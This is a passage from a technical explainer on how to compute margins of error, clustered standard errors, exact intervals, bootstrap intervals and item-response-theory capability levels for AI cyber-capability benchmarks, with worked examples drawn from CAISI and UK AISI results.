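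The o1 results are almost two years old, but a recent model shows the same pattern on a different kind of work. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks that required operating a computer. The model got full marks on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on six tasks in none. Differences between attempts at the same task account for only about 7% of the variance. The average score, which includes partial credit, had a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs, which a reader could easily mistake for the margin of error. The share of tasks with full marks was 87.2%, and its standard error as an estimate for similar tasks is about 4.6 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) likewise reports the standard deviation across ten runs of a 500-task benchmark. That is a good measure of how much the score would vary if the same test were repeated,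 but not of how much it would vary on other tasks.

The practical rule is to average the attempts at each task first, then calculate the standard error from the spread of those averages:

standard error = (standard deviation of the task averages) / √n.

This automatically includes the right amount of both kinds of variation for a claim about similar tasks. Best-of scoring counts all the attempts at a task as one success or failure, so the simple formula works again. For o1's best-of-ten score of 45%, it gives about 8 points, which matches the published figure.

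UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a tool that makes use of the fact that repeated attempts at a task become less informative. It tracks the uncertainty within each task and across tasks, and stops running attempts on a part of the evaluation once that part is precise enough. In tests on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA-Diamond, it saved 57 to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the score estimates. The savings will be smaller where evaluators planned few attempts, which is usual for expensive cyber tasks.

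### One cyber range with many attempts

A cyber range is the extreme case, because each range is a single task. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best models that UK AISI and CAISI cite completed it in 6 and 7 of 10. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives the probability that two equally good models would differ at least this much by chance. Kimi K3 and the best model had 8 successes in 20 attempts. If those 8 were distributed at random among the 20 attempts, one of the models would have at most one success about 2% of the time (p = 0.02). Evaluators usually accept a difference as real when this probability is below 5%, so ten attempts each are enough to conclude that the best model is more reliable than Kimi K3 on this range. For the model with 6 successes, p is 0.057, slightly above that threshold.

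None of this applies to other ranges. With one task, n is 1, so dividing by n does not reduce the between-task variance B. Estimating B takes at least two ranges, but an assumed value can show roughly how large the problem is. If a model succeeds on 70% of attempts on average, and its success rate varies between ranges with a standard deviation of 30 points, then B is 0.09 and W is 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12. Ten attempts at one range give a standard error of 32 points for ranges in general, and a hundred attempts give 30. Ten attempts at each of three ranges would give 18.

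The real variation may be smaller. UK AISI found that its results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on The Last Ones were broadly consistent with those on its other ranges. This is some reason to expect Kimi K3 to trail on the other ranges too, but the evidence comes from testing other models on those ranges, and more attempts at The Last Ones could not have provided it.

### Partial credit and the ExploitBench error bars

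In CAISI's July 2026 table, ExploitBench appears to be more precise than CTF-Archive-Diamond, even though it has only 41 tasks to the latter's 285. Standard errors are around 1 point on ExploitBench and close to 3 on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

The likely reason, already apparent from GLM-5.2's score, is that CAISI counted every flag in every attempt as a separate result. It does not state its method or the number of attempts, but with three attempts, and so 41 × 16 × 3 = 1,968 outcomes, the simple formula reproduces all four published errors:

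| Model | ExploitBench score | Published error | Formula with 1,968 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 1.1 points | 1.12 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 1.1 | 1.11 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 0.9 | 0.92 |

No other whole number of attempts fits the published errors. Two attempts would give Mythos Preview an error of 1.4 points, and four would give 1.0. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, all four published errors match 285 outcomes, one per challenge. The CTF margins are therefore reasonable for similar challenges, while the ExploitBench margins are valid only if a model's 48 outcomes on the same vulnerability are independent.

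The flags clearly depend on one another, because each tier makes the next one possible. In Lee and Brumley's standard setup, Mythos Preview ran the patched code on all 41 vulnerabilities, triggered the bug on 37, got at least one of the flags inside the sandbox on 35, and got beyond the sandbox on 21.

Statisticians call results that belong together in this way clustered. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance. For clusters of m outcomes each, it is

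1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the intraclass correlation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) defines this as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups, or B/(B + W) in the notation above. If ρ is 0, clustering does no harm. If ρ is 1, all the outcomes in a cluster are the same and each cluster counts as one result. For o1 on Cybench, a cluster was the ten attempts at a task, and ρ was about 0.20/0.23 = 0.87. The design effect was 1 + 9 × 0.87 = 8.8, so 400 attempts carried as much information about similar tasks as 45 independent results would have.

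ExploitBench has 48 outcomes per vulnerability, so even a weak correlation has a large effect:

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent outcomes | Error for Mythos Preview | Error for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,968 | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 345 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 19.8 | 99 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 48 | 41 | 7.7 | 6.4 |

CAISI has not published the scores for each vulnerability that are needed to calculate the correlation, but Lee and Brumley's counts for Mythos Preview allow a rough guess. If the model captured every flag in each tier it reached, it would have all 16 flags on each of the 18 vulnerabilities where it took control of the program, and two on each of the four where it never triggered the bug. The standard deviation between vulnerabilities would be about 30 points, which makes the standard error 30/√41 = 4.7 points and ρ about 0.4.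 This assumption overstates what the model captured, since one flag was enough for a tier to count as reached, and Lee and Brumley used best-of-three scoring without coaching. Still, the estimate suggests that the margin of error for new V8 vulnerabilities is several times wider than the published one.

With a margin of error of 5 points instead of 1, the 36-point gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2 is still far too large to be due to chance. But a 5-point gap between two models, which would look decisive with errors of 1.1 points, might be due to chance.

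A margin of error for the score on the 41 vulnerabilities alone should reflect only how much the model's results vary from one attempt to the next. The model attempted all 41, so differences between vulnerabilities add no error. The published margins of error don't isolate the variation between attempts, so they could be too wide or too narrow for this purpose.

Evaluators with access to the full results can avoid guessing ρ by calculating one score per vulnerability, averaged over flags and attempts, and using the standard deviation of the 41 scores. Miller's formula for clustered standard errors does the same and also handles clusters of unequal size. When he applied it to DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, has functions for such calculations.

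The same care is needed when tasks share an origin. If a CTF collection includes four challenges built on one vulnerable program, a model that analyzes the program correctly may solve all four. The program is then the cluster, so an evaluator who draws a random subset should count programs as well as challenges.

### When a model never succeeds, or always does

Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities. The usual formula is useless here, because √(0 × 1 / 41) is 0 and the interval would run from 0% to 0%. An exact interval starts from the question of how high the true success rate could be before a result of 0 out of 41 became implausible. If the true rate is u, the chance of 41 failures in a row is (1 − u)⁴¹. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% of error at each end, so its upper limit solves

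(1 − u)⁴¹ = 0.025,

which gives u = 1 − 0.025^(1/41) = 0.086. The result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8.6% on similar vulnerabilities. Some evaluators put the whole 5% at the upper end, since the rate can't be below zero, and get 7.0%. Either figure is far below the average of 20 out of 41 for the most capable models, so the difference in exploit development is well established. But a model with a rate of 8% would still produce about eight working exploits from a hundred vulnerabilities, which an attacker might find quite satisfactory.

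Even with three attempts per vulnerability, the result would still be 0 out of 41. Counting all 123 attempts separately would lower the upper limit to 3.0%, but only by treating repeated failures on the same vulnerability as independent evidence.

A score of zero is even weaker evidence when only part of the benchmark was run. Suppose the evaluator had run only 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, chosen at random, and seen no successes. The upper limit on the success rate for similar vulnerabilities in general would be 1 − 0.025^(1/20), or 16.8%. For the benchmark itself, the limit depends on how many successes there could be among the 21 untested vulnerabilities. If there were five, a random draw of 20 would miss all of them 2.7% of the time, and if there were six, 1.2% of the time. Five is the largest number with a probability of at least 2.5%, so the exact upper limit is five of the 41, or 12%.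 Like the finite-population correction, this method accounts for how much of the benchmark was run, but it also works for a count of zero, which the ordinary formula can't handle.

A model that succeeds in every run still has a margin of error. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on UK AISI's Zero Energy range. The exact interval for its success rate starts at 73.5%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure problem cut one other run short. Its interval starts at 71.5% if that run is left out and at 61.5% if it is counted as a failure. The unfinished run makes some difference, but either way the results support the finding that the model usually succeeds. Help Net Security reports that a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than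 UK AISI intended, so the intervals apply only to the range as it was when tested.

Rare successes also make early stopping risky. If a model succeeds once in 200 attempts, an evaluator who stops after 20 failures will most likely never learn that it can succeed. UK AISI says "a single rare success can be the whole point of the test," so it built optstop to require more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

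### Drawing tasks within difficulty levels

An evaluator who knows how hard the tasks are can do better than a single draw from the whole benchmark, by drawing some tasks from each difficulty level and weighting the levels by size, as with the short and long tasks earlier. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Suppose that an evaluator runs half of UK AISI's 70 narrow tasks in this way, one attempt per task, with these invented results:

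| Level | Tasks in the set | Tasks run | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Apprentice | 25 | 12 | 9 |
| Practitioner | 19 | 10 | 4 |
| Expert | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The weighted estimate of the full-run score is

(18 × 8/9 + 25 × 9/12 + 19 × 4/10 + 8 × 1/4) / 70 = 63.4%.

Each level contributes its own error, and the squared errors add up. With Nₕ tasks in level h, of which nₕ ran and the model solved a share pₕ, the squared standard error is the sum over the levels of

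(Nₕ/N)² × pₕ(1 − pₕ)/(nₕ − 1) × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ).

Dividing by nₕ − 1 instead of nₕ corrects a slight underestimate of the spread, which matters for groups as small as four. The resulting error is 5.4 points. A simple random draw of 35 tasks with the same 22 successes would have an error of 5.9 points, so knowing the levels reduced the error about as much as running three more tasks would have.

The gain is modest because tasks within a level still differ a good deal. It would be larger for a model that solved nearly everything at the two lower levels and nearly nothing above them. Stratification also prevents the sample from including too few tasks from one level. If the evaluator drew 35 of the 70 tasks at random without regard to level, there would be a 13% chance of getting two or fewer of the eight expert tasks, whose results may matter most to readers.

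The formula can understate the error for small groups. If the model had failed all four expert tasks it was given, the formula would have added no error for that level, as though the other four were certain failures too. The exact method gives an upper limit of three tasks out of the eight that the model could solve. Those three would add 4.3 points to the overall score, so an evaluator should report the limit for such a level separately.

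### The bootstrap over tasks

The formulas above are enough for averages, and Miller considers resampling methods unnecessary for them. Resampling is useful when the reported number is a more complicated function of the results, such as UK AISI's time horizon, which has no simple formula for its error. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

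The bootstrap uses repeated random sampling instead of the formula. A computer draws n tasks at random from the n tasks that were run, putting each one back after drawing it, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the reported number from this sample and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results serve as the confidence interval.

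The computer must draw whole tasks for the interval to be correct. In the earlier example, the model always solves 20 of 50 tasks and always fails the other 30. If the computer redraws only the attempts within each task, it will get exactly 40% every time and the interval will have no width. If it redraws tasks, the results will have a standard deviation of 6.9 points, as the formula predicts. On ExploitBench, the computer should draw vulnerabilities, each with all its flags and attempts. With a stratified sample, it should draw within each level.

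UK AISI resampled both tasks and attempts 1,000 times for its time horizons. Resampling attempts as well as tasks counts the noise between attempts twice, because each task's average already includes it. This makes the interval slightly too wide, but the effect is negligible when results vary much more between tasks than between attempts at the same task, as in the o1 results.

Bootstrapping over the tasks that were run gives the margin of error for a model's score on similar tasks in general. The margin for its score on the full benchmark is smaller. If the n tasks run were a simple random sample of the benchmark's N tasks, an evaluator can calculate this smaller margin by multiplying each bootstrap result's distance from the original estimate by √(1 − n/N), which is 0.89 for 60 tasks out of 285. This works for averages but may not work for a time horizon, for which simulating results for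 the missing tasks is safer.

The bootstrap can only reuse results that the evaluator has. A model with 0 successes in 41 tasks will have 0 in every resample, so the bootstrap wrongly gives a margin of error of zero, as the formula does, and the exact interval is still necessary. UK AISI's time horizons for the strongest models it tested have a similar limitation. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so no resample can include a failure on one of them.

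## Estimating one capability level from an incomplete table of results

CAISI's capability charts show a single level for each AI model, estimated from several benchmarks, although some models have no results on some of them. The overall chart in CAISI's July 2026 report covers 35 models and 15 benchmarks. CAISI fitted the cyber chart separately. The report names four cyber benchmarks used to estimate the levels: ExploitBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond, and the older Cybench and CVE-Bench.

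*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's average score on a subset of questions depends on the difficulty of that subset as well as the model's capability. Averaging whatever scores each model has can therefore make a model look more capable simply because it was tested on easier questions. Item response theory (IRT) corrects for this.

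### The one-parameter model

CAISI uses the simplest common version of IRT. Each AI model i has a level θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

When the level equals the difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. The odds, p/(1 − p), are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so each one-unit increase in level relative to difficulty multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Statisticians call this unit a logit. This version is called one-parameter because it distinguishes tasks only by difficulty.

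Nobody knows the levels or difficulties in advance, so a computer estimates them all together from the table of results. For any set of guesses, the formula gives a probability for each recorded result: pᵢⱼ if the model solved the task, and 1 − pᵢⱼ if it failed. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and the computer looks for the levels and difficulties that make it as large as possible. In practice, it maximises the logarithm,

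sum over the observed cells of [ xᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ + (1 − xᵢⱼ) ln(1 − pᵢⱼ) ],

where xᵢⱼ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An empty cell adds nothing to the sum, so a task that a model never took counts neither for nor against it.

The best-fitting level is the one at which the formula predicts as many successes as the model achieved on the tasks it took. Suppose a benchmark has 20 easy tasks with difficulty 0 and 20 hard ones with difficulty 2, both in logits. A model that takes all 40 and solves 20 gets a level of 1.0, because at that level the formula predicts 14.6 successes on the easy tasks and 5.4 on the hard ones. If the evaluator runs only the easy tasks and the model solves 15, its level is 1.10. If the evaluator runs only the hard tasks and the model solves 5, its level is 0.90. These two levels are almost the same, although the raw scores are 75% and 25%.

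Leaving out the empty cells is safe if the gaps depend only on the model and the task. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes the gaps in AI result tables as missing by design, and says their pattern carries information because newer models tend to be more capable. That pattern alone doesn't bias the estimated level, since every model has its own level and every task its own difficulty. Refusals and crashes still bias the level if they depend on how the attempt was going, just as they bias an average. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) gives the same warning about its own IRT model.

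### The points scale and its zero

CAISI converts logits to points so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds. One logit is therefore 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. In May, CAISI described the scale as 200 points for three times the odds, which is the same scale with the square root of 10 (3.16) rounded to 3. It called the levels "IRT-Estimated Elo", after the chess ratings, in which 400 points also mean tenfold odds.

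The effect of extra points on the success rate depends on the starting rate. An extra 400 points raises a 50% chance of solving a task to 91%, but a 3% chance to only 24%.

The likelihood does not determine where zero lies, because adding 100 points to every level and every difficulty leaves the differences between them, and so the predicted results, unchanged. The evaluator has to choose a reference, such as an average difficulty of zero or a fixed level for one model. CAISI does not say which reference it uses. In its May evaluation, the overall level was 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1260 for GPT-5.5. These levels have no meaning on their own, but the 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. A level of 800 on the overall chart is also not comparable with 800 on the cyber chart, because the two charts come from separate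 fits.

### How old and new benchmarks connect

Two models can share a scale without having taken any of the same tasks, provided that other models connect them. In this invented example, only the middle model took both benchmarks, and all the tasks within each benchmark are equally hard:

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | No result |
| Linking model | 90% | 20% |
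| Newer model | No result | 50% |

On the old benchmark, the linking model has 9 to 1 odds of solving a task and the older model has even odds, so the linking model is ln 9 = 2.20 logits, or 382 points, ahead. On the new benchmark, the newer model has four times the odds of the linking model, so it is 241 points above the linking model and 623 above the older one. For the empty cells, the fit predicts that the newer model would solve about 97% of the old benchmark and the older model about 3% of the new one.

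This comparison assumes that the linking model is equally capable on both benchmarks. If its developer had trained it heavily on the skills in the new benchmark and it had scored 35% there instead of 20%, the newer model's estimated lead over the older one would be 133 points smaller, even though neither model had changed. Using several linking models from different developers would reduce the effect of one such model on the estimate.

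The link is also subject to chance error. With 100 tasks in each benchmark, the newer model's 623-point lead would have a 95% margin of error of about ±171 points, and the linking model's 90% score would contribute more to that margin than any other result. A model that scores near the top of a benchmark is a poor link because passing or failing a few more tasks by chance changes its estimated odds a lot.

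In CAISI's cyber fit, the models tested on Cybench or CVE-Bench as well as the newer benchmarks make it possible to place all the results on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, links general benchmarks in the same way. Its Capabilities Index estimates the relative difficulty of 41 benchmarks from models tested on several of them, according to the index's *Overview*. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* required at least two tasks for each system and three systems for each task in its experiments. A table can meet these low minimums and still split into two groups of models and tasks with no results linking them. The distance between the groups on the scale would then be arbitrary, so the evaluator should check for such a split before fitting anything.

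When adding a new model, the evaluator can refit the whole table or keep the existing task difficulties and estimate only the new model's level. A refit uses all the evidence but can shift every existing level. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) keeps the task parameters fixed so that models from different half-years share a common scale. Any error in the fixed difficulties then affects the estimated level of every model added later.

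### How much each benchmark counts

In an ordinary fit, every task counts equally, so the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond would count about seven times as much as the 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench. CAISI avoided this in its May fit by giving equal weight to each benchmark within a domain, and to each of the five domains it covered: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI does not state the weights for the separate cyber fit in its July report.

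To weight benchmarks equally, the evaluator can divide each task's term in the log-likelihood by the number of tasks in its benchmark. The weighting matters when the gap between two models differs across benchmarks. For example, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 nearly tied on ExploitBench but not on CTF-Archive-Diamond. If we treat all tasks in a benchmark as equally hard, GPT-5.5's lead on the capability scale is about 19 points for ExploitBench and 162 for CTF-Archive-Diamond. Its overall lead is about 90 points if the two benchmarks have equal weight and about 145 if all tasks do. Neither weighting is wrong, but readers need to know which one the evaluator used.

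### The standard error of a level

The precision of a level depends on how strongly the results would change if the level changed. For a task with success probability p, raising the model's level by a small amount raises that probability by p(1 − p) per logit. Over all the tasks the model took, the expected number of successes therefore rises by

I = sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

per logit. Statisticians call I the information. The number of successes also varies by chance, and its variance is the same sum, so its standard error is √I. Dividing the chance error in successes by the number of successes per logit gives

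standard error of the level = √I / I = 1/√I.

A task on which the model has an even chance contributes 0.25 to the information, the most any task can. A task at 3% or 97% contributes only 0.029, because the evaluator could have guessed the result beforehand. With p(1 − p) multiplied by the number of tasks, the formula gives:

| Tasks and success rate | Information | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
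| 41 tasks at 50% each | 10.25 | 0.312 logits, or 54 points | ±106 points |
| 285 tasks at 50% each | 71.25 | 0.118 logits, or 21 points | ±40 points |
| 41 tasks at 3% each | 1.19 | 0.916 logits, or 159 points | ±310 points |

If a model has an even chance of solving each of n tasks, the 95% margin on its estimated level is about 681/√n points. This is the smallest margin n tasks can give, so it can be used to check published intervals. In May, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall level a margin of ±28 points, which would need at least 590 tasks, each attempted once. GPT-5.4 mini had the widest margin of the four models in the table, at ±46. It also appears to be the only one without a score on ARC-AGI-2, the table's abstract-reasoning benchmark, after technical problems with its run. The missing score probably explains the wider margin, but CAISI does not say how it calculated the margins.

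A score near 50% doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. If a model had a 97% chance of solving each of 20 tasks and a 3% chance of solving each of another 21, its average score would be about 49%, but the margin on its estimated capability level would be around ±310 points, as in the table's last row. The evaluator would learn only that the model's level lies somewhere between the difficulty of the easy group and that of the hard group.

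The symmetric margin is also inaccurate when successes are rare. At a 3% success rate, a model would be expected to solve just over one of 41 tasks. If it solves exactly one of 41 equally hard tasks, the exact interval for its success rate runs from 0.06% to 12.9%, which extends about 640 points below the estimated level and 310 above it. If it solves none, the likelihood keeps rising as the level falls, so there is no lowest plausible level. The evaluator can still report the exact method's upper limit of 8.6%, which puts the model's level at least 410 points below the difficulty of the tasks.

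Weighting changes the formula too. With a weight wⱼ for each task, the squared standard error is

sum of wⱼ² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / ( sum of wⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) )².

Suppose a model took 41 exploit tasks and 285 CTF tasks, with a 50% chance of solving each. If every task counts equally, the 95% margin of error on its estimated level is ±38 points. If the two benchmarks count equally, the margin grows to ±57, because the 41 exploit tasks then determine half the level. A model that took only the CTF tasks would have a margin of ±40, so under equal benchmark weighting it would look more precisely measured than the model that took both. This is misleading, because the margin covers only chance error on the tasks each model took.

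### What this error omits

The formula 1/√I treats the task difficulties as known, but they are also estimates. Four models in CAISI's July table have ExploitBench scores. If each of the four had an even chance at a task, the standard error of that task's difficulty would be a full logit, or 174 points. Over 41 tasks, most of these errors cancel out, and a new model's margin grows only from ±106 to about ±119. An error shared by all the tasks does not cancel out. If other benchmarks have placed those four models 50 points too high, the difficulty of every ExploitBench task is also 50 points too high, and so is the level of any model tested only on ExploitBench. Running more attempts or adding tasks of the same kind would not fix this.

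Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks have far more questions and far fewer test-takers than the exams for which the standard estimation tools were built. With so few models, there are often tasks that all of them solve or none do, which is rare in exams taken by thousands of people. The likelihood alone gives such tasks an infinitely low or high difficulty, so the evaluator needs an additional assumption about the range of difficulties.

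The formula also assumes that a one-logit increase in capability has the same effect on the odds of success on every task. If some tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others, the stated margin can be too wide or too narrow. And it assumes that results are independent once the model's capability level and the tasks' difficulty are known. CAISI does not say how the cyber fit handles partial credit. If the fit counts ExploitBench's 16 flags per vulnerability separately, the margin will be too small, for the reason given earlier for plain scores.

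A larger omission is that cyber capability may not be a single thing. GPT-5.5 leads by 19 points on one benchmark and 162 on another, but the statistical model can fit only one lead, which falls in between, and 1/√I does not reflect the disagreement. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human*, a post on the forum LessWrong, addresses the same problem in Epoch's index by giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one. For a partly tested model such as Kimi K3, whose level came from ExploitBench alone, the wider interval on the chart reflects the small number of tasks but not necessarily the kinds of skill that went untested.

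Models in the same table can differ enormously in precision. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates one capability number for each of 782 models from incomplete benchmark data, reports standard errors from 0.033 to 3.337 on its own scale, with a median of 0.135. Noisy estimates are also more likely to be extreme, so anyone who picks out the highest or lowest levels will tend to pick models that were lucky or unlucky. In its later price analysis, the paper corrects for this by pulling each estimate towards the average for models that came on the market in the same month. Under the usual correction, a model keeps a share

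τ² / (τ² + s²)

of its distance from that average, where s is its standard error and τ is the standard deviation of true levels within the month. If τ were 150 points, a model with 41 tasks at 50% would keep 88% of its distance, and one with 41 tasks at 3% would keep 47%. This makes sense when the levels feed into a further calculation. For a chart that is supposed to reveal whether a new model lags behind its contemporaries, it seems a poor choice, because it partly assumes the answer.

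### Filling in a score for a benchmark

An imputed score reverses the calculation. Once the fit has produced the model's level and the tasks' difficulties, the formula gives a probability of success on each task that the evaluator did not run. The imputed full-run score is

(tasks solved + sum of pⱼ over the tasks not run) / N,

where N is the number of tasks in the benchmark. The model that solved 15 of 20 easy tasks had a level of 1.10 logits, so it has a 29% chance on each of the 20 hard tasks. Its imputed score is (15 + 20 × 0.29)/40, or 52%. An evaluator who instead filled each gap with the more likely outcome would mark all the hard tasks as failures and get 37.5%, which is too low.

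CAISI's 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on CTF-Archive-Diamond is an imputed score. The July report repeats it from May without a margin, although every measured score in the same table has one. The size of the subset that CAISI ran matters because an imputed score can depend heavily on results from other benchmarks. In May, CAISI described a single fit across all five domains. If the 32% came from that fit, DeepSeek V4 Pro's results in mathematics and software engineering helped determine its predicted success on CTF challenges.

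The May table suggests how strong this influence could be. GPT-5.4 mini had an overall level of 749 and scored 32% on the CTF benchmark, while Opus 4.6 had a level of 999 and scored 46%. A straight line between these two points gives about 35% at DeepSeek V4 Pro's level of 800. That is so close to 32% that readers can't tell whether the score reflects hundreds of CTF attempts or only a few.

### A margin for an imputed score

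Imputing one number for each gap and then treating the table as complete hides the uncertainty. Multiple imputation makes it visible by filling the gaps many times with different plausible results. For each round, the evaluator:

1. draws a level at random from a normal distribution around the estimate, using its standard error as the standard deviation;
2. calculates the chance of success on each missing task at that level;
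3. draws a success or a failure for each missing task with that chance;
4. calculates the score for the completed benchmark.

The evaluator should draw the level at random in each round, because otherwise every round would share any error in the estimated level and the rounds would look too similar. If the difficulties are uncertain, the evaluator should draw them at random in each round too.

Donald Rubin worked out how to combine the rounds. Let M be the number of rounds, U the average of the squared standard errors that the completed scores would have on their own, and D the variance of the scores between rounds, calculated with M − 1 in the denominator. The estimate is the average of the completed scores, and its squared standard error is

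T = U + (1 + 1/M) × D.

The 1/M covers the error from using a limited number of rounds.

For the model that took only the easy tasks, the level is 1.10 with a standard error of 0.52 logits. Five illustrative rounds might go as follows:

| Level drawn | Chance on each hard task | Hard tasks solved, of 20 | Completed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 18% | 2 | 42.5% |
| 0.89 | 25% | 5 | 50.0% |
| 1.15 | 30% | 6 | 52.5% |
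| 1.41 | 36% | 10 | 62.5% |
| 1.67 | 42% | 7 | 55.0% |

The average is 52.5%, and D is 53.1 in squared percentage points. If the evaluator wants the score that a full run of these 40 tasks would have produced, a completed table has no further error, so U is 0. Then T is 1.2 × 53.1 = 63.8, and the standard error is 8.0 points. If the evaluator wants a score for similar tasks in general, U is the average of s(1 − s)/40 over the completed scores s, which is 61.3. Then T is 125, and the standard error is 11.2 points.

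Five rounds are too few for a final figure, because the standard error of the full-run score must then be multiplied by 2.78 instead of 1.96 to get a 95% interval. Rounds take very little computing time because the computer only draws random numbers, so an evaluator might as well use a thousand. In this example, the standard error for the full run would then settle at about 7.3 points, giving a 95% interval from roughly 38% to 66%.

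This margin is correct only if the hard tasks are 2 logits harder for this model, as they were for the others. A model that was unusually bad at them might solve only 1 of 20 and score 40% on the full benchmark, near the bottom of the interval. The evaluator ran no hard tasks, so they could not have detected this weakness from the model's own results. An imputed score is much more reliable when the completed tasks cover the same range of difficulty as the missing ones.

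When they do, the result is close to a simple formula. With n of N tasks run, the standard error of the imputed full-run score is about

√( A/n × (1 − n/N) ),

where A is the average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) over the tasks. This is the earlier formula for a random subset, with A in place of p(1 − p) for the overall score. A is smaller whenever difficulties vary, because the fit already accounts for part of the spread in results.

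Suppose CAISI ran 60 of the 285 CTF challenges, chosen at random, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of success was 75% on a third of the challenges, 18% on another third and 3% on the rest. These chances average 32%, and A is 0.121. The standard error would be 4.0 points, compared with 5.4 for the plain average, and the 95% interval would run from about 24% to 40%. These inputs are invented, but CAISI could do the same calculation with the real ones and report a margin of error with the 32%.

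The evaluator should not put the imputed results back into the table and refit the levels. The imputed results contain no new evidence about the model, so counting them as attempts would only make its level look more precise than it is.

### Other ways to model the results

CAISI chose the one-parameter model for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination aⱼ to each task:

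pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

The higher a task's discrimination aⱼ, the faster the chance of success rises with the model's level. The task's information becomes aⱼ²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), so when the chance of success is even, a task with a discrimination of 2 gives as much information as four tasks with a discrimination of 1. The effect of a points lead also now depends on the task. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by 10 when aⱼ is 1 and by 100 when aⱼ is 2.

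Under the two-parameter model, two AI models that solve the same number of tasks can get different levels. For example, a suite might have ten tasks with a discrimination of 2 and ten with 0.5, all equally difficult. Model A solves seven of the high-discrimination tasks and five of the others, while model B solves five of the high-discrimination tasks and seven of the others. Both solve 12 of 20, so the one-parameter model places both 70 points above the tasks' difficulty. The two-parameter model places A 69 points above it and B 16 points above it.

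Whether the extra flexibility helps depends on the amount of data. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond have 326 tasks between them, so the two-parameter model adds 326 numbers to estimate, and some tasks have results from only a few models. A single misleading result could then give a task a high discrimination, and so a large influence on every later model's estimated capability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* uses the two-parameter model and also sets a minimum chance of success from guessing, which is 1/k for a multiple-choice question with k options. Cyber tasks hardly need the guessing term because a secret flag is almost impossible to guess. For a small table of cyber results, a reasonable compromise is to estimate one discrimination for each benchmark instead of one for each task.

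The generalized linear mixed models that Keller and colleagues recommend also estimate a latent capability for each AI model. They treat task difficulties as random draws, so a task that only three AI models took gets a difficulty close to the benchmark's average unless the results strongly suggest otherwise, and no estimated difficulty is infinite. According to NIST's summary, mixed models give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than methods based on averages, but they require more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. If the same is true of cyber tasks, human labels are a poor substitute for other AI models' results when predicting how a model would do on the tasks it didn't take.

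Epoch's Capabilities Index uses overall benchmark scores instead of results on individual tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which serves as the discrimination parameter. The slopes vary considerably. A model must gain about 13 index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do so on WeirdML.

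Epoch fits its index to whatever scores exist, without imputing missing ones, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. If a model qualifies, Epoch also uses its scores outside that range. The four-score minimum is blunt, but it excludes the models whose capability levels would be least reliable. Epoch also publishes an index for cyber alone, which Barry uses in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to compare the open-weight model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models.

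Epoch's treatment of error is more cautious than the formula 1/√I. It estimates how much models' scores on each benchmark scatter around the values that their capabilities predict. That scatter includes differences in skill as well as chance, and adding tasks to the benchmark would remove only the chance part. *A benchmark is a sensor*, another LessWrong post, uses the slope, difficulty and scatter to work out how precisely one benchmark measures a model's capability. For a model that scores 50%, the standard error in index points is

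scatter / (slope × 0.25).

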